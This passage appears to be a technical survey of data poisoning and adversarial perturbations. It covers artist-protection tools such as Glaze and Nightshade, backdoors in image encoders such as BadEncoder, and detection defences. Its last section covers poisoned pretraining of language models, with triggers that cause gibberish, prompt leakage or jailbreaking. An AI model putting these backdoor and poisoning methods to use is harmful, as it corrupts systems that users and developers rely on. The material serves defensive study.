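Most backdoor attacks on diffusion models require the attacker to train the model. Artists and people who appear in photographs have much less control. They can alter a picture before posting it online, but someone else decides whether and how to train on it. They are technically the attackers, because they change training data to spoil a model's output, and their opponent is whoever trains the model.

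That opponent may be an individual who fine-tunes a finished model to copy one artist's style or to make fake pictures of one person. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) say in *Glaze* that 20 artworks can be enough to copy a style, and that fine-tuning took 18 minutes on average on an ordinary graphics card. Their tool, also called Glaze, is meant to stop such copying. Nightshade, a later tool from the same group at the University of Chicago, targets companies that collect images in bulk to train general-purpose models.

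### Raising the prediction error

Stable Diffusion and similar models use an autoencoder, whose encoder turns a picture into a latent code z. They add noise to z rather than to the picture, and a denoising network learns to remove it. An altered picture can therefore disrupt either the encoder or the denoising network.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, aim at the denoising network. Their method, AdvDM, looks for a small change to the picture that will

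maximise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²,

where z_t is the altered picture's code after t steps of added noise. This is the usual noise-prediction loss, which the trainer will try to minimise. AdvDM averages over many random draws because it can't know which noise the trainer will use.

Suppose a code is a single number and the network has learned to expect 0.4. With ᾱ_t = 0.25 and noise of 0.3, the noisy code is 0.46 and the network correctly predicts 0.3. If the altered picture has the code 0.7 instead, the noisy code is 0.61. The network treats the whole increase as noise and predicts 0.47. With the same altered code and noise at ᾱ_t = 0.81, where less of the noise is mixed in, it predicts 0.92.

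A high loss at the start of training doesn't protect a picture by itself, because training lowers the loss. In the example, a network fine-tuned on the altered picture soon learns to predict 0.7, and the error disappears. The artist benefits only if the network learns something useless to the copier in the process. According to *KVeil* (2026), which describes a method for protecting videos, later methods therefore also account for how a surrogate model changes during training.

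*Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) applies the same objective to photographs of people, to stop others from making fake pictures of them with DreamBooth. It assumes that every photograph the opponent has is protected. In a test with four photographs, the protection still worked when two were unaltered, but it weakened as the share of unaltered photographs rose. This is a serious limitation because most people already have unprotected photographs online.

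### Glaze as a latent attack

Glaze aims at the encoder. It picks a target style T that differs from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's, and uses a style-transfer model Ω to repaint her picture x in that style. It then looks for the change δ that will

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

Φ is the encoder, and α is the weight of the penalty. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network, which matches human perception better than adding up pixel changes. The penalty is zero until the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit p.

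This method applies the latent attack on variational autoencoders to the autoencoder inside the image generator, with the repainted picture's code as the reference output. The main difference is that the trainer uses the altered image's code to train the denoising network instead of decoding it straight away. The network then associates the artist's name with the wrong style.

The experiments on VAEs showed that autoencoders are hard to fool with small changes. Glaze makes the task easier by choosing a target with the same objects in the same places, so the perturbation only has to change the style. The perturbation also doesn't need to reach the target. Shan and colleagues argue that a code partway between two styles produces an incoherent blend, which is little use to someone who wants a convincing copy.

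Artists compared original works with imitations and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. The table shows the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful", with p = 0.05 wherever Glaze was used.

| Test | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| No protection, current artists | 4.6% |
| Glaze, current artists | 94.3% |
| Glaze, historical artists | 93.3% |
| Copier's model has a different encoder | over 90% |
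| Only a quarter of the artist's work protected | 87.2% |
| Copier processes the images to weaken the protection | over 85% |

The researchers also uploaded Glaze-protected works to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images. The artists rated the protection successful in about 92% of cases, so Glaze worked at the time against at least one system the researchers couldn't inspect.

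In these ratings, artists counted the protection as successful if an imitation had the wrong style or was a poor picture. The distinction matters most for the processed images, where quality fell, because a copier who found a cleaner way to process them might get much better results.

### How Nightshade poisons a concept

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, use a similar perturbation to corrupt a model's response to a particular word. An attack that makes a model draw cats when users ask for dogs has four steps:

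1. The attacker collects pictures of dogs whose captions clearly describe dogs.
2. She uses an image generator to make typical pictures of cats.
3. She alters each dog picture so that its features come close to those of a cat picture, while keeping the visible change below a limit.
4. She posts the altered pictures with their original captions.

Each picture still looks like a dog to a person and has a correct caption, but during training the model repeatedly receives the word "dog" together with the features of a cat. The attack therefore affects everyone who asks the model for a dog.

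Poisoning a model trained on billions of images need not take millions of altered ones, because the training data usually includes only thousands of images for any particular concept, as Shan and colleagues point out. If a dataset of a billion images contains 2,000 pictures of some animal, 100 added poisoned pictures would make up 0.00001% of the dataset but nearly 5% of the pictures of that animal.

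Five percent could still be too little if the poisoned images pushed the model toward different outputs. Nightshade therefore uses typical examples of the replacement concept as its targets, so that the poisoned images reinforce each other. Fewer than 100 of these images were enough to control SDXL's response to a prompt.

The researchers attacked four models: one they trained from scratch on a million captioned images, and finished versions of Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, which they updated with 100,000 images each. The figure of 100 poisoned images is less surprising given the size of these updates. If a word appears in one caption in a thousand, an update of that size contains about 100 clean examples of it, so 100 poisoned images would make up half of the new examples. The finished model has also learned from its original training data, but the result still gives little indication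 of how many poisoned images would be needed in a run with billions of new ones.

The damage spread to related concepts, as expected, because the model represents related words with similar embeddings. Poisoning "dog" also affected prompts for puppies and wolves, and poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons. Attacking many unrelated concepts at once stopped the model from producing usable images for any prompt.

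### Testing the protections from outside

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another tool that targets the encoder. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected and unprotected versions of 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Paid online workers then compared images from the two models for overall quality and similarity to the artist's style.

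The score was the share of judgements that favoured the picture from the protected works. A score of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a score near 0% means it worked almost perfectly.

Glaze did worse than expected even when the researchers didn't try to get around it. They used a standard public fine-tuning script instead of the one from the original evaluation, and the score was 30%, although they calculated from the original results that it should have been at most 10%. The comparison is imperfect because artists had judged the original imitations one set at a time, while the online workers chose between pairs. But the protection also weakened when the researchers changed only the script, and an artist can't control which script a copier will use.

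Ordinary image processing weakened the protections further. The most effective of the four methods tested, which used existing public tools, gave a median score above 40% for each of the three protections. The copier didn't need to know how the protection worked or have access to the model's parameters.

The researchers also report that picking the best result from the four methods always beat training on unprotected works. If all the pictures were equally good, the best of four would beat a single competitor about 80% of the time by chance, so this result doesn't show that protected works produce better imitations. The test is still realistic, because a copier can make several attempts and keep the best.

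Protection varied widely between artists. It often seemed strongest where the model couldn't copy the style well even from unprotected works, so little of that protection came from the tool. The study was also small, and most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in research that might expose weaknesses in the tools. The online workers may have missed differences that artists would notice, though they are perhaps more like the customers an artist could lose.

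### The developers' replies

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze developers (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) objected that the earlier IMPRESS attack had little effect for artists who weren't already well represented in the base model. That objection doesn't apply to the 2024 attack, whose most effective method scored 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary artists with little presence in the model's training data.

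The developers acknowledged in a note on the Glaze website that the new attack significantly affected version 1 and somewhat affected version 2.0. They argued that the attack often removes details of the artwork along with the protection, particularly in faces and textured or high-contrast pictures. They later added that the attackers' own code produced better images than the developers' first attempt to reproduce the attack. They released version 2.1, which they say is more resistant.

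Updating the protection doesn't help with images that someone has already downloaded. An artist can protect her pictures again and replace them on her own site, but a copier may have kept the old versions or may find them in an archive. Hönig and colleagues regard this as a basic disadvantage for the artist, who has to act first, while the copier can wait until someone finds a way around the protection.

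The two sides mostly disagree about whether an imperfect tool does more good than harm. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The developers compare Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison works less well for pictures already posted than for future ones, because attackers can return to old pictures with new methods, while a spam filter doesn't have to protect old messages again. The developers acknowledge on the Glaze website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that it works poorly for styles the base model already knows.

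### Detecting Nightshade

Nightshade's developers designed it to be hard to filter out. In *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (Keegan, 2023), lead developer Shawn Shan says it would be very hard for a company to separate good data from bad. Nightshade's user guide advises artists not to label poisoned pictures as poisoned, because trainers would then remove them.

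*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) showed that trainers may not need the label. Its system identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need to post about 500,000 poisoned images for 100 to get through. Performance could be lower on images from the web, but a filter that discards almost no clean data would have little downside for the trainer beyond the computation it requires.

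LightShed relies on the protection tools being public, which lets anyone produce examples and learn what the tools' changes look like. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the regular structure of these changes, and suggests that less regular ones might be harder to detect. Foerster and colleagues report that one model can detect changes made by several protection tools, including Glaze.

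If an artist wants companies to leave her work out of their training data, a company that detects and discards every poisoned picture has done what she wants. LightShed is a bigger threat than detection alone because it can also remove the changes, which would let a company train on the picture. Its developers say on their website that they want to help artists build stronger tools, and they share the code only on request for research.

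### Protecting a style and poisoning a model

Glaze has to keep working for as long as someone might want to imitate the artist. Later imitators may use processing tools and base models with new encoders that didn't exist when she posted her work.

As Shan confirmed to Keegan, a picture poisoned with Nightshade has no effect on models that have already been trained and works only if someone collects it later. It must then get through the company's filters along with enough others that target the same concept. If the attack succeeds, a method discovered afterwards for cleaning the pictures won't repair the model, although the company could retrain it or return to an earlier version. The Nightshade researchers trained or updated all the models in their experiments themselves, so the results don't show how many poisoned pictures would get through a company's data collection.

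*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose image models can undo many kinds of protection. Unlike LightShed, this approach doesn't need training on examples made with the protection tools. Keeping a tool's code secret, as the Glaze developers do to make attacks harder, would therefore offer little defence against it.

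Some newer protections are designed to withstand processing. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains a model to generate perturbations and rewards it when they still work after random attempts to remove them. Removing this reward weakened the protection even on images the copier had not processed. The researchers suspect that the random processing makes the perturbations less dependent on one exact version of the text-to-image model, which would help because fine-tuning changes the copier's model.

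*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) instead builds part of the protection into the image model before release. The publisher trains the model to respond strongly to protected images and makes that response hard to remove by further training. This gives artists some influence over the copier's software, but only if publishers cooperate and copiers use their models. The experiments covered one base model (Stable Diffusion 2.1), one protection tool (Mist) and one attempt to remove the safeguard. They do not show whether the approach would withstand the image processing that defeated the earlier tools.

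## Image encoders trained without labels: perturbations and poisoned pretraining

A company that wants to sort or search photographs usually downloads a pretrained image encoder, such as CLIP or Meta's DINOv2, instead of training its own. It then trains a small classifier on the embeddings. The encoder often stays frozen, so a shop's search page and a traffic-sign reader may run the same network.

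An attacker can download that encoder too. The classifiers on top receive only embeddings, so if she can give a picture of a dog the embedding of a banana, they will all treat it as a banana. She doesn't need to know what the classifiers do. She can alter images after training, poison the pretraining data or publish an encoder with a backdoor.

### One perturbation for all images

Early untargeted attacks used a single δ for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, had found such patterns for classifiers. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-Agnostic Adversarial Examples*, looked for them in encoders. In its simplest form, the attack on an encoder E will

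maximise the average of distance(E(x + δ), E(x)) over many images x, with δ inside a fixed limit.

The attacker needs some images to compute the average, but they can be different from the images used for pretraining or for the later task.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, tested the 2023 attack AdvEncoder on eleven encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker used CIFAR-10 to prepare the attack and limited perturbations to 10/255. The encoders' average accuracy at reading house numbers (SVHN) fell from 65.2% to 12.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

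### Steering images towards a chosen embedding

A targeted attack needs more than a single shared perturbation. Suppose an encoder returns a single number, and three images have the embeddings 0, 4 and 10. If the encoder is linear, a shared perturbation shifts all three embeddings by the same amount. A large shift moves them all away from their original values, but moving them all to 6 requires different shifts of +6, +2 and −4.

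*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, from May 2026, therefore trains a generator G that makes a different perturbation for each image. The attacker picks a "threat image" x_t, and the generator learns to

minimise 2‖E(x + G(x)) − E(x_t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖.

This attack resembles the latent attack on variational autoencoders, but without the decoder. Its threat model is stricter than in the earlier encoder attacks because the attacker has the encoder but doesn't know the task or its data, and an altered image counts as a success only if the later classifier gives it the same label as the threat image.

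The main tests used ten small encoders, all pretrained on CIFAR-10. The table shows average success rates.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | Animals-10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

These rates include images that already belonged to the threat image's class, roughly one in ten for CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The paper gives no numerical limit for the perturbations, so they may be larger than in studies that use a limit of 8/255. Raising the weight on the first term from 2 to 5 made the perturbations noticeable.

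A single shared perturbation did much worse. When the attacker's images came from Animals-10, it succeeded on 34.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 76.1% of STL-10 images and 9.1% of Animals-10 images, averaged over seven encoders. On some encoders the rate was close to zero, so the perturbation had moved even images that belonged to the target class out of it.

Success also depended on the distance measure. When the generator matched only the direction of the embeddings, not their length, it succeeded on every image for some encoders and on none for others. A classifier on top of the encoder can respond to length as well as direction, so an embedding with the right direction may still get the wrong label.

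Fine-tuning the encoder for the later task gave little protection against the attack. The average success rate stayed above 99% for five of six encoders fine-tuned on STL-10 and was 84% for the sixth. The attack also worked on CLIP, with success rates from 68% to 100% depending on the datasets.

Perturbations made for one encoder worked less reliably on other encoders, where they succeeded at average rates of 56% to 81%. Individual rates ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%. All of these encoders had the same architecture and pretraining images, so transfer to an unfamiliar encoder would probably be harder.

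The attacker also has less control than the word "targeted" suggests. She knows her images will be put in the same class as the threat image, but not which class that will be. For example, CIFAR-10 has no elephant class, so a classifier trained on it will assign an elephant image to whichever class fits best.

### Matching an image to unrelated words

CLIP gives the attacker a more direct way to choose a label, because it places images and text in the same embedding space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the most similar. The attacker can therefore use a phrase as her target and

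maximise cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(phrase)), with δ inside a fixed limit.

The two embeddings don't have to match exactly. For example, a photograph of a dog might start with a similarity of 0.30 to the dog phrase and 0.18 to the banana phrase. The attack succeeds once the banana phrase has the highest score of all the phrases. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks of this kind between images, text and sound. An altered image can also mislead a captioning model or an image generator that takes the embedding as input.

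### Poisoning image-caption pairs

An attacker can attack CLIP without access to the model by adding captioned images to its training data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes two such attacks.

In the targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular photograph by adding copies of it to the training data with captions about something else. To get a photograph of a dog classified as a banana, for example, she pairs it with several different captions that mention bananas. Training pulls the photograph's embedding towards all of these captions, and so towards what they have in common.

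In the backdoor attack, the attacker pastes a small patch onto many different images and gives them all captions about bananas. The patch is the only visual feature these images share, so the model learns to associate it with bananas. The attacker can then paste the patch onto any other image.

Carlini and Terzis used Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned images. The targeted attack could succeed with three poisoned examples (0.0001% of the data), while the backdoor took about 300 (0.01%). The difference makes sense because the backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never processed, while the targeted attack only needs the model to memorise one picture. Whether an outsider could get the examples into a web-scale dataset is a separate question that also arises for language models.

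Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) repeated the backdoor attack on OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model in *DEFUSE*. They poisoned 500 pairs in a subset of 50,000, and the trigger worked on 95.2% of images. Their poisoning rate was a hundred times the original, so the result confirms that the attack works but not that the original rate is enough in a large training run.

### Image-only training: two things in one picture

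Ordinary contrastive learning trains an encoder to represent two random crops of the same image similarly. There are no captions to falsify, so an attacker has to put the two things she wants the encoder to associate in the same image.

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) does this by joining two images. One is the picture the attacker wants misclassified, and the other comes from the class the attacker wants it assigned to. Suppose the pictures sit side by side and training takes two random crops, each a quarter of the total width. Each crop has a one-third chance of falling entirely within the left picture and a one-third chance of falling entirely within the right. The two crops therefore show different pictures in 2 × ⅓ × ⅓, or 22%, of cases, and when they do, training pulls their embeddings together. With crops 40% as wide as the joined image, this happens in only 5.6% of cases.

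*CorruptEncoder* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) plants a backdoor in a similar way. It puts an object from the target class and a trigger in separate places on a background image, so that one random crop is likely to contain the object and the other the trigger. An older attack, SSL-Backdoor, pastes the trigger onto images of the target class. As in the attack on deep clustering, the trigger must survive the random crops and colour changes, but it often appears in both crops. The network can then match the crops by the trigger alone, without learning to associate it with the object.

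PoisonedEncoder affects only images that the attacker chose before training, but the attacker doesn't have to alter them later, so there is no trigger to detect. CorruptEncoder works on any image to which the attacker can add the trigger.

The backdoors' success rates depend heavily on the set-up. In the DEFUSE experiments, SSL-Backdoor used 650 poisoned images and worked on 51.2% of triggered images. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, used a bigger encoder trained by a different method. There, all seven image-only backdoors, including SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder, worked on at least 94% of images.

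### BadEncoder: the backdoor in the loss

An attacker who controls the training doesn't have to rely on lucky crops. In *BadEncoder* (2022), Jia, Liu and Gong start with a clean encoder f and train an altered copy f' to

minimise −cos(f'(x + trigger), f'(r)) − λ₁cos(f'(r), f(r)) − λ₂cos(f'(x), f(x)),

averaged over a set of unlabelled images x. Here r is a reference image from the class the attacker wants, and "x + trigger" is x with the trigger pasted on. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

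The first term moves triggered images close to the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the clean encoder puts it, so that a later classifier still assigns it to the right class. The third preserves the embeddings of ordinary images.

Without the third term, the encoder could return the reference embedding for every image, making the first two similarities equal to 1. But if ordinary images have an average similarity of 0.2 to the reference image, the third similarity would be only 0.2, and nobody would adopt such a useless encoder. The ReD attack on GANs uses the same idea, with the clean model's outputs as the reference.

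A classifier built on the altered encoder inherits the backdoor even if its owner trains it only on clean, correctly labelled images. But the attacker must guess a class that the owner will use, because she has to choose a reference image from it.

BadEncoder gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, which can make the attack detectable. A later attack, DRUPE, spreads these embeddings out so that they look more like those of ordinary images. BadCLIP attacks image-text encoders and uses a faint noise pattern as its trigger instead of a visible patch.

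### DEFUSE: reconstructing the image

DEFUSE looks for images whose embeddings don't match their content. It fine-tunes a diffusion model, SDXL, to generate an image from the suspect encoder's embedding. If a photo of a dog with the trigger has the embedding of a banana, the diffusion model should generate a banana. A separate encoder, DINOv2, then compares the generated image with the original, and the defender flags the original if the similarity is below a threshold.

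The comparison has to use embeddings because an accurate drawing of a dog may show it in a different pose. On BadEncoder, DINOv2 similarity gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for pixel differences. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one.

The defender needs a trustworthy reference encoder and enough images to fine-tune the diffusion model, but doesn't need the pretraining data, the trigger or any poisoned examples. In the table, recall is the share of triggered images that DEFUSE flagged, and precision is the share of flagged images that were triggered.

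| Backdoor | Attacker controls | Success without defence | DEFUSE recall | DEFUSE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | Data | 51.2% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| CTRL | Data | 63.6% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| BLTO | Data | 87.2% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Data | 95.2% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| BadEncoder | Training | 84.1% | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| DRUPE | Training | 99.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| BadCLIP | Training | 88.9% | 92.2% | 83.2% |

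DEFUSE's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. An older detector, DBCL, also reached 0.96 against Carlini and Terzis's attack, but at most 0.79 against the other attacks. DEFUSE's main advantage is that it works against many kinds of backdoor.

The precision figures would be much lower in ordinary use. The test sets seem to have contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, since detectors that failed had a precision of about 50%. If so, DEFUSE flagged about 20% of clean images in the SSL-Backdoor test. If only one image in a hundred carried the trigger, 96% of its alarms would be false. Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test with 1% of the data poisoned, in which each defence could discard up to 10% of the images. Every defence failed except DEFUSE and DBCL, which cut the success rate of Carlini and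 Terzis's attack to 10% or less.

They also tested an attacker who knows the defence and can compute gradients through all of it. The attacker adds a perturbation of up to 16/255 to a triggered image to make the drawing resemble the original, which reduced the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before checking them raised it to 0.90, but an attacker who expected the noise could average over it when preparing the perturbation. The perturbation may also weaken the backdoor, since one way to improve the drawing is to move the embedding back towards the correct one. The AUROC therefore needs to be read alongside how often the altered triggers still work.

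Poisoning the defender's own data had little effect on detection, even when as many as 30,000 of the images used to fine-tune the diffusion model, about 3.3% of the total, were backdoored.

DEFUSE is less useful for repairing images. Replacing each triggered image with its reconstruction cut the success rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack from 95.2% to 8.0%, but CLIP then classified only 22% of the images correctly.

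### The Platonic Defense: comparing several encoders

Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar. The Platonic Defense treats a mismatch between encoders as a sign of tampering. Its name comes from a hypothesis that they are all converging on the same description of the world.

The defender runs each image through the suspect encoder and several trusted reference encoders. A small network learns to give a low score when all the embeddings come from the same image and a high score when the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different image. A related network repairs suspicious embeddings by moving them towards values that fit the reference embeddings. Neither network requires labels or examples of the attack.

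With DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP2 as references, the repair network cut the average success of the seven image-only backdoors from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, compared with 77.5% on clean images. Most of the remaining success came from Noisy Alignment, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which still worked on 18% of images. The other six worked on about 1% on average. For two backdoors in CLIP, success fell to zero and accuracy on triggered images rose to 54.8%.

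Chen and colleagues prove that the average gap between matched and mismatched scores is at least as large as the information the suspect and reference embeddings share. The proof assumes an ideal scoring function and a mismatched embedding that comes from another image chosen at random. A backdoor instead sends every triggered image to the same target class, so the mismatch may be small for an image that already resembles that class.

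The defence also reduced the success rate of ordinary perturbations from nearly 100% to 36.3% on average. This rate counts any wrong answer as a success, and the defended model already got 21.4% of unaltered images wrong, so the perturbations added only about 15 percentage points to its error rate.

To test an attacker who knows the defence, the researchers used four references, including AIMv2 and VLM2Vec, and let the trigger affect some of them too.

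| References affected by the trigger | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.5% |
| One, but not SigLIP2 | 0% | 58.9–59.9% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | 0–0.5% | 49.1–52.8% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 46.2–78.2% | 4.1–7.3% |
| All except SigLIP2 | 3.9% | 34.3% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 67.9–96.0% | 0.3–0.4% |
| All four | 100% | 0% |

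The paper concludes that the defence usually tolerates one corrupted reference. But which reference is corrupted evidently matters more than how many are, since an attacker did better by corrupting SigLIP2 alone than by corrupting the other three. Adding references therefore gives limited protection if the repair network relies mainly on one of them.

DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense both protect users from an untrusted public encoder by trusting other public encoders. This is reasonable if different organisations trained the encoders on different data, but less so if those organisations all collected the same poisoned web pages. As with earlier defences that rely on a clean model, a company could replace the suspect encoder with DINOv2, unless it has already built its systems around the suspect encoder's embeddings.

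### Fine-tuning against perturbations

The defence by Lei and colleagues, called ZePAD, is for a user who trusts her encoder but expects perturbed images. She takes two public encoders and fine-tunes both on perturbed images, using labels. She also trains a third encoder on her own clean images. Each has its own classifier, and ZePAD averages their predictions with weights proportional to

c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5)),

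where m is the highest class probability from that classifier. If the three values of m are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the most confident classifier gets 70% of the weight, compared with 45% if the weights were proportional to m itself. The idea is that the clean-trained encoder should be most confident on ordinary images and the other two on perturbed ones.

The table gives average accuracy with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker knows both public encoders.

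| Task | Clean, before / after (%) | Attacked, before / after (%) | Attacked, both encoders known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 / 93.6 | 22.4 / 78.3 | 80.1 |
| STL-10 | 82.6 / 82.5 | 52.0 / 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Animals-10 | 88.5 / 98.1 | 54.2 / 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 / 94.5 | 17.2 / 74.9 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet-20 | 63.1 / 73.4 | 33.2 / 62.5 | 52.4 |
| House numbers | 66.4 / 94.6 | 13.1 / 87.0 | 89.1 |

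"Zero-sacrifice" in the paper's title means that the defense shouldn't lower clean accuracy. In these tests, clean accuracy hardly fell on average, though it dropped by up to 3.8 points for individual encoders. The large gains on clean images probably come from training an extra encoder on the task's own data, which would help even without an attack. In one test, removing that encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.0%.

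Much of the robustness also seems to come from using several encoders. In the same test, accuracy on attacked images was 35.5% without a defence, 59.4% with three encoders but no fine-tuning on perturbed images, and 74.7% with the full method. The attacker had designed the perturbation for one encoder, and it didn't transfer well to the others.

An attacker who targets all three encoders together might do much better. Lei and colleagues call their last test "white-box", but the attacker knows only the public versions of two encoders, not the fine-tuned weights or the locally trained encoder. On four of the six tasks, accuracy was higher in this test than when the attacker knew less. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different combinations of encoders, but extra knowledge should not make an attack weaker. A more demanding test would run projected gradient descent through the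 whole system, including the weights that combine the predictions.

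## Language models: poisoned pretraining text

Companies first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider may be able to mount a data-only attack just by writing documents.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability for every possible next token, and training minimises

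−[log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …],

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a document. The right answer at each position is whatever token comes next, so the author of a document supplies the answers as well as the questions. If she writes that one brand of printer is the most reliable, training makes that claim more probable in similar contexts. If she always follows a rare trigger with the same kind of text, the model learns to continue the trigger that way, which gives it a backdoor.

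### Four attacks on 0.1% of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers then turned each model into a chatbot using clean data, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers.

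| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Context extraction | Repeats its own prompt after a trigger | Leaked more than a handwritten request did, in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Jailbreaking | Obeys harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
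| Belief manipulation | Favours a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Favoured the attacker's choice more often |

The jailbreaking trigger still changed the models' behaviour, but it often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models weren't capable enough to learn the intended behaviour, so this result doesn't show that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a stronger model. The belief test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it measures a shift in preference but not how often users would receive the false claim.

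The denial-of-service attack clearly survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and a rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. However, every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments couldn't show whether the percentage of poisoned tokens or their absolute number mattered.

### Success with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training text by giving larger models more clean text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three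 random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a few hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model can't learn which random token comes next, but it can lower its loss by spreading its probability evenly across the vocabulary after the trigger. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a model that predicts normal prose might give a random token a probability of one in a billion, for a loss of 20.7. Spreading the probability evenly reduces the loss to 12.2, but it also makes the model produce gibberish when it generates text after the trigger.

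The researchers scored the attack by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how quickly their share of the training tokens shrinks as the training set grows, and how many documents an attacker would need if the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the tokens instead.

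| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

At this ratio, the largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. If 250 were also enough for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000003% of it. That figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens.

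### Why clean text dilutes a trigger so little

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean text also made little difference when they kept model size fixed.

A simpler reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so millions of extra web pages don't directly counteract the poison. With Nightshade, by contrast, every clean picture of a dog weakens the effect of the poisoned ones. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should be closer to constant for rare triggers than for attacks on common topics.

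The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches, the groups of examples that the model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the trigger. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered across many batches, so this should rarely matter in practice.

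### Fine-tuning experiments

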